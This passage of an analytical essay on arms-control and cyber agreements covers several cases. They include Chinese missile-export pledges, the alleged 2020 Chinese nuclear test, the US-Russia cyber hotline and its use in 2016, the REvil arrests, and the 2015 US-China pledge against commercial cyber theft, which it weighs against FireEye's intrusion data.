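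Later that year, according to American officials, China shipped M-11 missiles to Pakistan anyway. Beijing denied breaking its promise. The dispute was partly technical because the M-11's advertised range was slightly under 300 km, but it could fly further with a lighter warhead. President George H. W. Bush had also just approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, which Beijing saw as breaking an American promise. China may have been retaliating, exploiting loose wording, or both.

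A second agreement in 1994 closed the gap in the wording. China agreed not to export missiles "inherently capable" of meeting the 300 km range and 500 kg payload thresholds, whatever their advertised performance. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and in 2002 it published export rules and a control list.

These promises changed some Chinese behaviour. Sales of complete missiles became rare, though Newsweek reported in 2014 that China had sold medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. According to the report, the United States quietly consented after the CIA checked that the missiles could not carry nuclear warheads. Exports of parts and machinery continued. Within a year of the 2000 pledge, Washington sanctioned a Chinese company for helping Pakistan's missile programme, and it was still penalising Chinese suppliers for the same thing in 2024.

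Beijing usually answers that it enforces its laws and that American sanctions are illegal. Weak export controls can hardly explain 20 years of sales to the same customer, a close partner of China's, although, as Chayes and Chayes would point out, a government can fail to control thousands of exporters without wanting to break its word. Most likely, Beijing stopped the sales that caused the most trouble and tolerated many of the rest.

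### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

China announced a moratorium on nuclear tests in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it is not in force because it still needs ratification by nine states, including China, the United States and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Signatories still have a general duty not to undermine the treaty.

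China has more reason than its rivals to want new nuclear tests. Nuclear powers now design and maintain warheads largely by computer simulation, and they need data from real tests to check the simulations. China had carried out only 45 tests, with fairly crude instruments, when it stopped, while Rombach counts 1,054 American tests and 715 Soviet ones.

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban. DiNanno said that China had used "decoupling", setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75. The State Department put the yield at 10 tonnes of TNT, about a thousandth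 of the Hiroshima bomb.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing on an equal basis with other countries. That gave Washington a motive for the charge, but the charge could still be true.

The independent evidence is weak. The test ban treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), said that its network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far too small to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found features that could fit an explosion but that small earthquakes sometimes produce too. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said that the signal was weak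 and came from a single station, and that "we can't really confirm or deny" a test (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* compared images of the site from before and after the alleged test but said the truth was difficult to verify.

Rombach thinks the allegation should be taken seriously, although he agrees that the evidence is inconclusive. He interprets the second signal as the cavity collapsing after the blast. He also reasons that decoupling in rock weakens the signal by a factor of at least 20 to 40. An explosion that appeared to be 10 tonnes would therefore have been at least 200 to 400 tonnes, which is too large for the experiments the treaty allows.

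The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the explosion was decoupled, which is the point in dispute. Without decoupling, there is no reason to multiply the yield, and 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the signal. The CTBTO's coordinates also count against the collapse theory, because they put the two events almost 60 km apart, and a cavity would collapse at the site of the explosion. Estimated locations for such faint signals can be badly wrong, so the coordinates don't rule his theory out.

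Rombach also sees evidence against Beijing in its failure to offer a convincing explanation or make a formal counter-accusation. But a government that had done nothing might also have little to explain. Beijing also refused an earlier American invitation to observe the Nevada test site, which is slightly stronger evidence because it had little to lose by accepting, although Russia refused as well.

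If the test happened, its value would depend on its size. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang cites, explosions under 100 tonnes are useful for safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, while larger ones up to a kilotonne could help to improve warhead designs. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that could help to settle such cases, but only once it is in force, and the United States and China have both helped to prevent that.

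The two governments have at least discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNN's source said China had first raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If visits take place, experts would learn more from the test sites than from the laboratories.

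### Visibility and incentive compared

| Agreement | How easily others could see a breach | What a breach was worth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (Soviet Union) | Very hard to see | A lot, in Soviet eyes | Secret breach until 1992 |
| ABM Treaty (Krasnoyarsk radar) | Very easy | A cheaper warning radar | Breach, exposed in 1983 |
| INF Treaty, to 2001 | Fairly easy, with inspectors | Little as the Cold War ended | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
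| INF Treaty, after 2001 (9M729) | Hard to prove in public | A whole class of missile | Secret breach, then collapse |
| New START | Easy for launchers, hard for warheads after 2020 | Very little | Limits largely kept, then open suspension |
| Test ban (China) | Very hard for small explosions | Useful design data | Unproven allegation |
| Missile export pledges (China) | Easier for whole missiles than for parts | Income and a stronger partner | Partly kept |

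The two worst breaches, Biopreparat and the 9M729, were hard to prove and valuable to the military. New START's limits lasted even while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, and exceeding them would have gained Russia almost nothing. China's exports followed a similar pattern. Its trade in missile parts, which is harder to detect, outlasted most of its trade in whole missiles.

A model in which governments weigh gains against the risk of exposure explains Krasnoyarsk poorly, because it does not account for a planning decision that nobody checked against the treaty. The Soviet Union started building the radar even though it was impossible to hide and offered only a modest saving. The case does suggest that visibility is useful even when it fails to deter, because Washington had six years to argue about the violation while the radar was still unfinished.

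Seven rows are too few to prove a rule, and the table relies on hindsight, since it is easy to call a breach valuable after a government has committed one. Before 1989 most Western officials would have said biological weapons were not worth the trouble, and they would have misjudged how Moscow saw them. The selection is also biased, because the table would list a treaty as kept if the violation had stayed perfectly hidden.

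China has a cleaner record than Moscow, but that is weak evidence that it would keep a limit that went against its interests. Moscow has admitted to two serious violations, and the evidence for a third is strong. No one has proved a Chinese violation on that scale. But Moscow signed many detailed limits that others could check, and later governments and defectors exposed much of what it had hidden. China has signed few such limits, and no change of government has opened its archives.

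## The cyber channel between the United States and Russia

Hacking is harder to trace to a government than an anthrax leak or a giant radar. An intruder can work through rented computers in several countries, so attribution (establishing who carried out a cyber operation, and with what confidence) may take months and rest on intelligence that agencies do not want to publish. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up communication lines for asking each other about suspicious cyber incidents. The United States sent its first warning over one of these lines in October 2016, when it already believed that the Russian government was behind much of the hacking.

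### The 2013 agreement

Obama and Putin (2013) announced three communication links between their governments in *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin*, issued on 17 June 2013 during a summit in Northern Ireland. They wanted to reduce "the risk of misperception, escalation and conflict", because one government might mistake hacking by criminals or a third country for an attack by the other. They did not promise to stop hacking each other, and they set no deadline for answering messages.

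The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links between the two countries. Their computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with malicious software, would exchange details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. Formal inquiries about serious incidents would go through the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could use a secure voice line to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, which advises the Russian president on security.

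Officials from both sides also formed a working group, which met in Washington that November and agreed to keep meeting regularly, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. The group had little chance to do so, because Washington suspended its parent commission in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea. The communication links formally remained in place, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* describes the cyber hotline as unused until the autumn of 2016, more than three years after the two presidents announced it.

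### The warnings of 2016

In June 2016 the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had broken into the network of the Democratic National Committee. American officials first took this for ordinary spying. They changed their minds over the summer, after WikiLeaks published about 20,000 stolen emails in July and the CIA briefed a small group of officials on what Moscow was doing. The Senate committee counted at least five direct American warnings to the Russian government before the November election.

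| Date in 2016 | Warning | Russian response |
|---|---|---|
| Not published | Secretary of State John Kerry to Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov, around a scheduled meeting | Not published |
| 4 August | CIA director John Brennan to Alexander Bortnikov, head of the FSB security service, on a scheduled call | Denial, and a claim that Washington did the same to Russian elections |
| 5 September | Obama to Putin in person, at a summit in China | Denial, and complaints about American interference |
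| 7 October | National security adviser Susan Rice to the Russian ambassador, with a letter for Putin | Denial about a week later, with a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power |
| 31 October | Message over the cyber hotline | Denial, and a claim to be a victim too |

The cyber hotline in this case was the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which carries encrypted email. Press reports called it the "red phone", although nobody made a phone call.

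Rice told the committee that the administration considered its warning delivered once Obama had spoken to Putin in September. She said it repeated the warning over the cyber link because Russian officials often objected that Washington wasn't using the standard official channels, and a message through the centres would answer that objection without escalating the dispute. But another senior official told the Washington Post that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging" (quoted in McClure, 2016, *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling*). The Americans seem to have wanted the message to look both routine and grave. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the link an ordinary communication line, a description that Voice of America rated false.

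Obama's aides also had practical reasons to send the warning through the centres. A written text suits a warning in which every word counts, and the leaders' hotline would probably have seemed too dramatic, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016). But the two governments had designed the link for sharing technical details of incidents that one of them might misread, and the aides were using it to tell Moscow to stop.

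The message was not very clear. The White House later said it concerned hacking aimed at state election systems, according to CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release*. Officials leaked part of the wording to NBC, including the line "We will hold Russia to those standards", which referred to international law and the law of armed conflict (NBC Philadelphia). An intelligence official complained to NBC that the message was muddled because it drew no clear line and named no consequences. By McClure's account, it also avoided saying outright who was responsible.

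The Senate committee knows of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side. Only three had any substance. The United States sent two of them, the opening warning and then some technical information about the hacking. In the other, Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said that some of the same hackers' work had also hit Russia.

Russian officials' account is self-serving but partly believable. Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, said that the first American request was vague and repeated press reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals US Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). This is close to what the intelligence official told NBC. Khramov said that a detailed request, with specific internet addresses, arrived only in early 2017, and that Russia then gave "exhaustive answers" which Washington never followed up.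 Nikolai Murashov of the FSB's cyber incident centre said that Russia answered before Donald Trump's inauguration that January, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged US Election Interference* (2018). If these dates are right, Moscow gave its full answer about two months after the first warning, when the election was already over. This is consistent with an American official's description of the early response as noncommittal.

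Moscow has also offered to publish the correspondence. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Lavrov repeated the offer in Washington in December 2019 and said that the Trump administration had refused it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo rejected the idea at the same press conference, according to RFE/RL. Lavrov risked little if he expected a refusal. But because of the refusal, outsiders have to rely on the committee's summary, which the government partly redacted, and can't judge how good the American evidence was.

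### Why the denial was cheap

An innocent government would deny an accusation of hacking, and so would a guilty one. The rule for updating a probability shows how little the American officials could learn from the reply:

odds of guilt after the denial = odds before × P(denial if guilty) ÷ P(denial if innocent)

If Russia was almost certain to send the same reply whether it was guilty or innocent, the reply was not evidence either way. Anyone in Washington who thought Russia was 95 percent likely to be guilty before reading it should have thought the same afterwards. An arrest or a confession would have changed the odds, but Moscow had no reason to offer either.

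The more successful messages in the US-Russian record were those the recipient could check. In 1967, Soviet forces in the area could watch the aircraft described in Johnson's message about the USS Liberty. When Russia gave notice of the Oreshnik launch in 2024, American sensors could show within half an hour that the missile was heading for Ukraine. Washington had no equivalent way to publicly test a Russian denial of hacking in 2016. US agencies said on 7 October that year that they were confident the Russian government had directed the email thefts. They did not yet blame it for the probing of state election systems, although most of the probing came from a Russian company's servers. A server's address can help identify who operates the server, but usually not who directed the activity. US prosecutors did not charge officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, until July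 2018.

Punishing Russia at once might have given its denial more serious consequences, but the administration decided against it for fear that Russia would do something worse before election day. Officials kept preparing penalties in case they saw further interference. On 29 December, seven weeks after the vote, the United States sanctioned the GRU and the FSB. It also expelled 35 Russian officials, formally in response to the harassment of American diplomats in Moscow. Russia did eventually face penalties for the operation, but they would presumably have been the same whatever it had written over the link.

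### Did the warnings deter anything?

Rice told the Senate committee that the Russians had been in a position to do more and had decided not to. She concluded that "our deterrence had some effect", though she said she could not be completely sure. Her deputy, Avril Haines, made a narrower claim, that Obama's warning in September had discouraged Russia from manipulating the vote itself. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress shortly after the election that the hacking of election systems seemed to have "curtailed".

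Facts that emerged later count against the broad version of this view. GRU hackers were looking for weaknesses in county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October. Days before the election, at about the time of the hotline message, they sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organisations in Florida. WikiLeaks also kept publishing stolen emails. Rice said the Russians already had these, so no warning could have prevented the theft, but a warning could in principle have stopped the publication and didn't. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly said at the time that the Russians' hacking was mostly complete. The committee found that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity".

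Haines's version is consistent with these facts, because investigators found no sign that Russia changed any votes. But we can credit the warnings only if we know that Moscow had planned to change votes, and it may never have intended to. It may also have found the job too hard, since the American agencies said in October that altering the count would be extremely difficult. Or a different threat may have deterred it. According to McClure, NBC reported four days before the election that American hackers had penetrated Russia's power grid, its telecommunications and the Kremlin's command networks. Gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime so that it can be disrupted later is called pre-positioning. If Moscow did hold back, the threat to its electricity supply seems a more likely reason than an email about international law.

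Rice's threat also had the weakness of a treaty whose breaches are hard to detect. She said the United States would have responded if it had detected new intrusions before the vote. Russia was probing election systems that autumn, but the US government did not learn the extent of this until later.

### SolarWinds and the limits of the links

In December 2020 an American security company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to a network management program sold by SolarWinds, a Texas firm. Around 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the hackers used them to break into a much smaller number of targets, including at least nine US federal agencies. In April 2021 the US government blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and imposed sanctions. The Russian government denied responsibility.

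As far as anyone has shown publicly, the SolarWinds hackers only stole information. The case is often listed as an example of Russian bad faith, but espionage broke no agreement with the United States, and American agencies spy on Russian networks too. The case better illustrates what the 2013 links could not do. Access used for spying can also be used for sabotage, so a government that finds an intruder in its networks has good reason to want to know the intruder's purpose. Only the intruder can say, and Russia could not have assured the United States that the SVR was merely spying without admitting to the operation.

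### The Geneva summit

Attacks by Russian criminals gave the two governments a more manageable subject to discuss. On 7 May 2021 DarkSide, a hacking group based in Russia, attacked the Colonial Pipeline company with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers so that the hackers can demand money. The attack forced the company to stop work for nearly a week. S&P Global (2021) reported that the shutdown disrupted petrol and diesel supplies across the American Southeast and East Coast.

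At their meeting in Geneva on 16 June, President Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, from energy to water, that he wanted to be off limits to attack. The two presidents did not agree on the list, but they agreed that experts would discuss what should be off limits and follow up on particular cases. Biden said in a press conference that he had asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and that Putin said it would matter (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference*, 2021). Asked whether he trusted Putin, Biden replied that the issue was "self-interest and verification of self-interest". He said it would be clear within six months to a year whether the arrangement had brought any order, and his test was whether Russia acted against ransomware criminals on its territory.

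The 16 categories came from existing American policy, and they cover so much of the economy that a ban on attacking any of them would have been very hard to enforce. That September, the ransomware gang BlackMatter attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. The cooperative argued that it counted as critical infrastructure because it was part of the food supply, but the gang disagreed. A shorter list would have led to fewer disputes, though it might also have looked like permission to attack everything else.

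Putin had a complaint of his own. In Rev's *Vladimir Putin Press Conference Transcript After Meeting With Biden in Geneva* (2021), he gave these figures for requests about cyberattacks:

| | 2020 | 2021, to mid-June | Answered, according to Putin |
|---|---|---|---|
| American requests to Russia | 10 | 2 | All |
| Russian requests to the United States | 45 | 35 | None |

These numbers come only from the Russian side, and Putin did not describe what was in the requests. He also said the American requests had received "exhaustive answers", the term Khramov had used for the reply to the 2016 warnings, so an answer may be no more than a denial. Washington might have had decent reasons for ignoring some of the Russian requests, for example if a reply would have exposed how American agencies track hackers. But if it ignored all 80, the United States did worse than Russia at simply answering messages.

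### The REvil arrests

The expert group worked under Russia's Security Council and the US National Security Council. According to Tufts University's *Mutual Warning*, Khramov led the Russian side, and Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, led the American side. In July 2021 another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, attacked the Florida software firm Kaseya and through it more than 1,000 businesses. Biden spoke to Putin by phone a few days later.

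Accounts of the following months differ. In September the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said he saw no indication that Russia was cracking down on ransomware groups. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, a Russian analysis, says the two countries had let a 1999 treaty on legal assistance go practically unused for years and revived it only that September. By its account, Russian police could start work only then, when American evidence about several gangs began to arrive. Both accounts could be true, since the evidence had barely begun to arrive when Abbate spoke. But Russia could have investigated the gangs without American help if it had wanted to.

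On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had arrested members of REvil in response to an appeal from the United States, according to Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022). RFE/RL reported that 14 people were detained, including two alleged to be behind the Kaseya attack, and that Washington had passed on information about the suspects through the expert group. An American official said that another of the men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Axios took this as a sign that such gangs are loosely organised, because investigators had attributed that attack to DarkSide rather than REvil.

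The arrests are the best result either government got from talking about hacking. American officials supplied names, and Russian officers detained people. The suspects were criminals, which helped because Moscow could act against them without admitting any wrongdoing of its own.

The timing of the arrests was suspicious, however, because more than 100,000 Russian troops were then massed near Ukraine. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reported that some observers thought Russia could have made the arrests months earlier and was now using them as a distraction. The American official said that in Washington's view the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine, but would not speak for the Kremlin's motives. Russia had long tolerated such gangs if they left Russian targets alone, so it had plenty of hackers to give up when it wanted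 a favour. Russian courts later convicted several of the men, mainly over stolen payment card data rather than their attacks on American companies.

### The end of the expert group

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the expert group stopped work within weeks. In Khramov's version, reported in TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*, Moscow had just sent the White House proposals for protecting both countries' critical infrastructure when Washington announced that it was closing the channel. Russian deputy foreign minister Oleg Syromolotov told TASS that the Americans gave no explanation, but the invasion was the obvious reason. Washington was cutting many of its ties with Moscow over it, and Russian hackers were attacking Ukrainian networks as part of the war.

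Russian officials are nevertheless probably right that the United States walked out. Washington had an understandable reason, but it gave up a group whose work had led to arrests two months earlier. Moscow and Beijing have also walked out of other channels.

The Russian statements are less clear about what closed. In 2022 Khramov said that a communication channel had closed, but in December 2025 he said that American participation in the working group had ended. The regular meetings and the exchange of evidence have stopped. The two governments still exchange launch notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, so either could presumably use them to send a question about a cyber incident.

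They had not returned by the end of 2025, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. The military dialogue that the two countries agreed to restore in February 2026 runs between their armed forces, not their security councils. Khramov told the newspaper Kommersant that cooperation could resume under the 1999 legal assistance treaty if Washington wanted it (Interfax, 2025). This offer is modest because the treaty deals with criminal cases. It could help the FBI pursue another ransomware group like REvil, if Moscow chose to cooperate, but it would not oblige Russia to explain what its intelligence services were doing in American networks.

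## The 2015 pledge between the United States and China on commercial cyber theft

In 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack each other to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The promise did not cover other hacking, and the United States and Russia never promised to stop hacking each other. Detected break-ins by Chinese hackers fell steeply around 2015, but most of the fall came before the promise. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken it.

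### What the two presidents promised

Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced the pledge on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets. The pledge covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the full wording in the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015).

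The pledge's qualifications exclude a lot of hacking. The pledge doesn't cover a spy who copies the plans of a fighter aircraft for his own air force, because he isn't helping a company to compete. The word "knowingly" also excludes a contractor who robs a foreign firm without officials knowing. CyberScoop noted that the pledge excluded espionage for national security, such as the theft of US government personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had said of that theft that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". The pledge also didn't prohibit either side from planting hidden access in the other's power grid.

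The distinction between commercial and other spying was an American idea. Obama said at the press conference that his government did not spy for commercial gain, so by its own account the United States gave up nothing. In Downs and colleagues' terms, all the depth of the agreement was on the Chinese side. Segal told a congressional commission in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022) that Chinese officials never seem to have embraced the distinction, and that several close American allies also ignore it.

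China made the pledge under pressure. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, and Beijing responded by shutting down a working group on cybersecurity, according to PBS's *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). In the summer of 2015 news reports said that Washington was preparing sanctions over cyber theft. This time Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate, probably because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's upcoming first summit in Washington.

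### The hotline and the ministers' talks

The two presidents also agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side answered the other's requests for help in dealing with malicious hacking. Officials could use a new hotline to raise problems with a request. The talks included the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, which the United States later accused of some of the worst breaches.

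Ministers met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. China sent senior officials to the June meeting even though the American homeland security secretary had pulled out after a mass shooting in Orlando. A separate group of experts, meant to discuss rules for state conduct, met only once.

The hotline was an email link that took almost nine months to set up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), Chinese participants at an unofficial meeting in Beijing said that it had since handled more than 2,000 incidents, mainly involving networks of hijacked computers, counterfeit websites and security flaws in websites.

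That is much heavier use than the cyber link with Moscow got in its first three years. But the figure comes from one side, and the incidents were mostly police matters in which neither government had anything to hide. The Chinese participants did not list break-ins by either country's spies, although such break-ins were the reason for the pledge.

The Trump administration replaced the talks with a new dialogue and held its first round in October 2017. Both governments reaffirmed the pledge there and said they would make full use of the hotline, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). They hoped to meet again in 2018. In October 2018, The Diplomat (2018) described another round as hard to imagine because relations had soured so much.

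### What FireEye counted

The main measurement of Chinese hacking in these years comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It found 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States.

FireEye also tracked how many of these compromises were active each month. *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (Segal, 2016) reports 60 in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By the start of September 2015, weeks before the pledge, the number was down to 10, according to MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks*.

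The monthly chart must count a compromise again in every month that the hackers stayed inside, because at 60 new break-ins a month they would have passed 262 in less than five months. A falling line could therefore mean that hackers broke in less often or that defenders removed them sooner.

The figures for the last few months on the chart are also bound to be too low, because victims often take a long time to notice an intruder. FireEye published in June 2016, so it could not include break-ins from that spring that nobody had found yet. This problem affects the September 2015 figure much less, so the evidence is stronger for the decline before the pledge than for the decline after it.

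FireEye could also see only what its customers and products showed it. If N compromises were really under way and FireEye had a chance p of detecting each one, it would expect to count

N × p

A drop in detected intrusions from 60 to 10 could come from a sixfold fall in either the number of intrusions or the share detected. Segal warned at the time that the hackers might have become harder to detect. Some probably had, but a sixfold improvement in hiding across 72 groups would be surprising, and FireEye found that at least one group hadn't changed its tools.

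Much of the decline was probably real, since people with other sources of information saw it too. Executives at the security firms Cylance and Trend Micro described a decline before the summit in Fortune's *Chinese computer hackers hit pause ahead of Obama summit* (2015), and the heads of the NSA and the CIA said much the same in 2016.

Some of the hackers had switched to targets in other countries. The Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Most of this activity would not appear in an American company's data.

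Even a complete count of break-ins would not show whether China kept the pledge, which allowed political and military spying. FireEye counted every kind of intrusion, including those. Identifying a violation of the pledge requires knowing who used the stolen files and for what purpose. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, hackers who had broken into an American technology company gathered data on navigation software, which could help a missile designer or a phone maker. FireEye put such cases in a "gray area". In June 2016, a senior American official told Reuters that the government was still not ready to say China was fully complying (Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)).

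### Why the break-ins fell

FireEye's numbers show that some of the suggested causes could not have started the decline. The April 2014 figure comes from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

| Date | Event | Active compromises |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant, a firm FireEye later bought, exposes a PLA hacking unit | 60 |
| May 2014 | US prosecutors charge five PLA officers | More than 70 the month before |
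| August–September 2015 | Press reports of planned US sanctions | 10 by early September |
| 25 September 2015 | The pledge | Under 10 that autumn |
| 31 December 2015 | Xi reorganises the PLA's cyber forces | Under 10 |

The pledge came when the fall in Chinese cyber intrusions was nearly over. Daniel McWhorter of FireEye told MIT Technology Review that China had already changed direction and that this made the agreement feasible. If so, Beijing pledged to make a change it had already begun. The pledge may still have helped to keep the number of intrusions low in 2016.

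The threat of sanctions probably explains why Beijing agreed to a pledge. It also fits the steepest part of the decline in hacking, which Reuters placed in the summer before the summit. It cannot explain the previous year's decline, because Obama did not create the legal power for such sanctions until April 2015. FireEye offered another possible reason for the summer drop, that somebody told the hackers to lie low to avoid embarrassing Xi during his visit.

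The 2014 indictments best match the start of the decline. Exposure alone had not lowered the count, which rose after Mandiant's report. But the charges could do little to officers who stayed in China, and Beijing's immediate response was to walk out of talks. The timing is also weak evidence because so much else was changing.

Xi was also bringing the PLA's hackers under tighter control. Segal has cited the creation of the Strategic Support Force, which combined the army's space, cyber and electronic warfare units, as one reason for the decline. But the force was created on the last day of 2015, so it can help explain the decline only if units started changing their behaviour while the reorganisation was still being planned. That is possible, and Xi had taken charge of a new party body for internet security in February 2014, but no outside observer has shown that it happened.

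Goldsmith (2016) suggests in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* that the United States helped Xi more than it coerced him. Xi's anti-corruption campaign was meant to stop officials from using state resources for their own ends, and some commercial hacking may have been that kind of abuse. In Goldsmith's view, exposing the hacking showed Xi what his own people were doing, so fairly mild American measures could have had a large effect. John Carlin, a senior Justice Department official, had similarly suggested that not everyone in the Chinese government knew about the hacking before Washington exposed it.

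FireEye's evidence loosely fits this. It saw no coordinated change among the groups. One kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools throughout. Another seems to have stopped attacking American targets but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. An order from Xi to every hacker should have produced a more uniform change, unless many groups weren't taking orders from the government. FireEye questioned how consistently the state directed them.

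Segal's later testimony suggests that Beijing was already planning to move espionage from the PLA to more skilled hackers in the MSS, and took diplomatic credit for the lull during the transition. In his words, Beijing "just intended to stop getting caught". Of these explanations, this one best predicts what happened next.

### The return of commercial theft

In November 2017 US prosecutors charged three men from Boyusec, a Chinese security company. They alleged that one of the men had stolen files on satellite navigation from the American firm Trimble in January 2016, within four months of the pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, so proving their case would not have proved a breach of the pledge.

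The accusations against the state came in 2018. In March, the US Trade Representative's office concluded that the Chinese government was conducting and supporting intrusions into American companies' networks, and in November it said that this had continued. The office was building the legal case for tariffs on Chinese goods, so it had a reason to make its findings as damning as possible. But in November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, also said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

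The most detailed case came in December, when the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. It said they belonged to a hacking group known as APT10 and worked with the MSS bureau in Tianjin. The group had broken into companies that run computer systems for other businesses, and through them could reach their customers' networks. Prosecutors said the group also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. The pledge prohibited the theft of customers' trade secrets to benefit Chinese firms, but not the theft of the Navy's records.

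China's foreign ministry accused Washington of making the story up and said that the Chinese government never takes part in or supports the theft of trade secrets. The two men have not stood trial, so no court has tested the charges. But thirteen other countries either joined the American accusation or expressed concern about such hacking, and some of them had no trade war with China that might have motivated a false accusation.

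Segal suggests that Beijing may have gone back to commercial hacking because of the Trump administration's tariffs and its limits on Chinese investment. With relations that bad, China had little left to gain from keeping its promise. That would be ordinary reciprocity, although the United States hadn't broken the pledge itself. But prosecutors dated APT10's campaign against the service companies to about 2014, and in 2021 they charged MSS hackers in Hainan over another campaign, which ran from 2011 to 2018. If the dates are right, some MSS hackers kept hacking throughout the supposed truce, and the trade war at most made an existing problem worse.

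China most likely cut back the clumsy, easily traced theft and continued much of the rest, much as it stopped selling whole missiles to Pakistan while the trade in parts went on. American companies probably got a year or two of relief, and the pledge deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

The 2015 pledge did not cover the Chinese hacking that most worries American officials today. In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments exposed a group called Volt Typhoon inside the networks of American infrastructure companies. US agencies later said that the group had broken into energy, water, transport and communications systems, and concluded that it was positioning itself for a crisis or war.

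The 2015 pledge did not cover hacking into critical infrastructure when the hackers were not stealing business secrets. Under a UN norm, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but a hacker who waits inside a water company's network has not yet damaged anything.

Chinese officials usually blamed the intrusions on a criminal group or accused the United States of imagining things. According to the Wall Street Journal, however, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry, indicated to members of the outgoing Biden administration at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024 that the hacking was a result of American military support for Taiwan (summarised in Paganini, 2025, *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*).

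Calling Wang's remarks an admission, as headlines did, is too strong. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the passage Schneier quotes in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* describes the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit confession, but Wang could have meant only that Washington should expect trouble if it keeps arming Taiwan.

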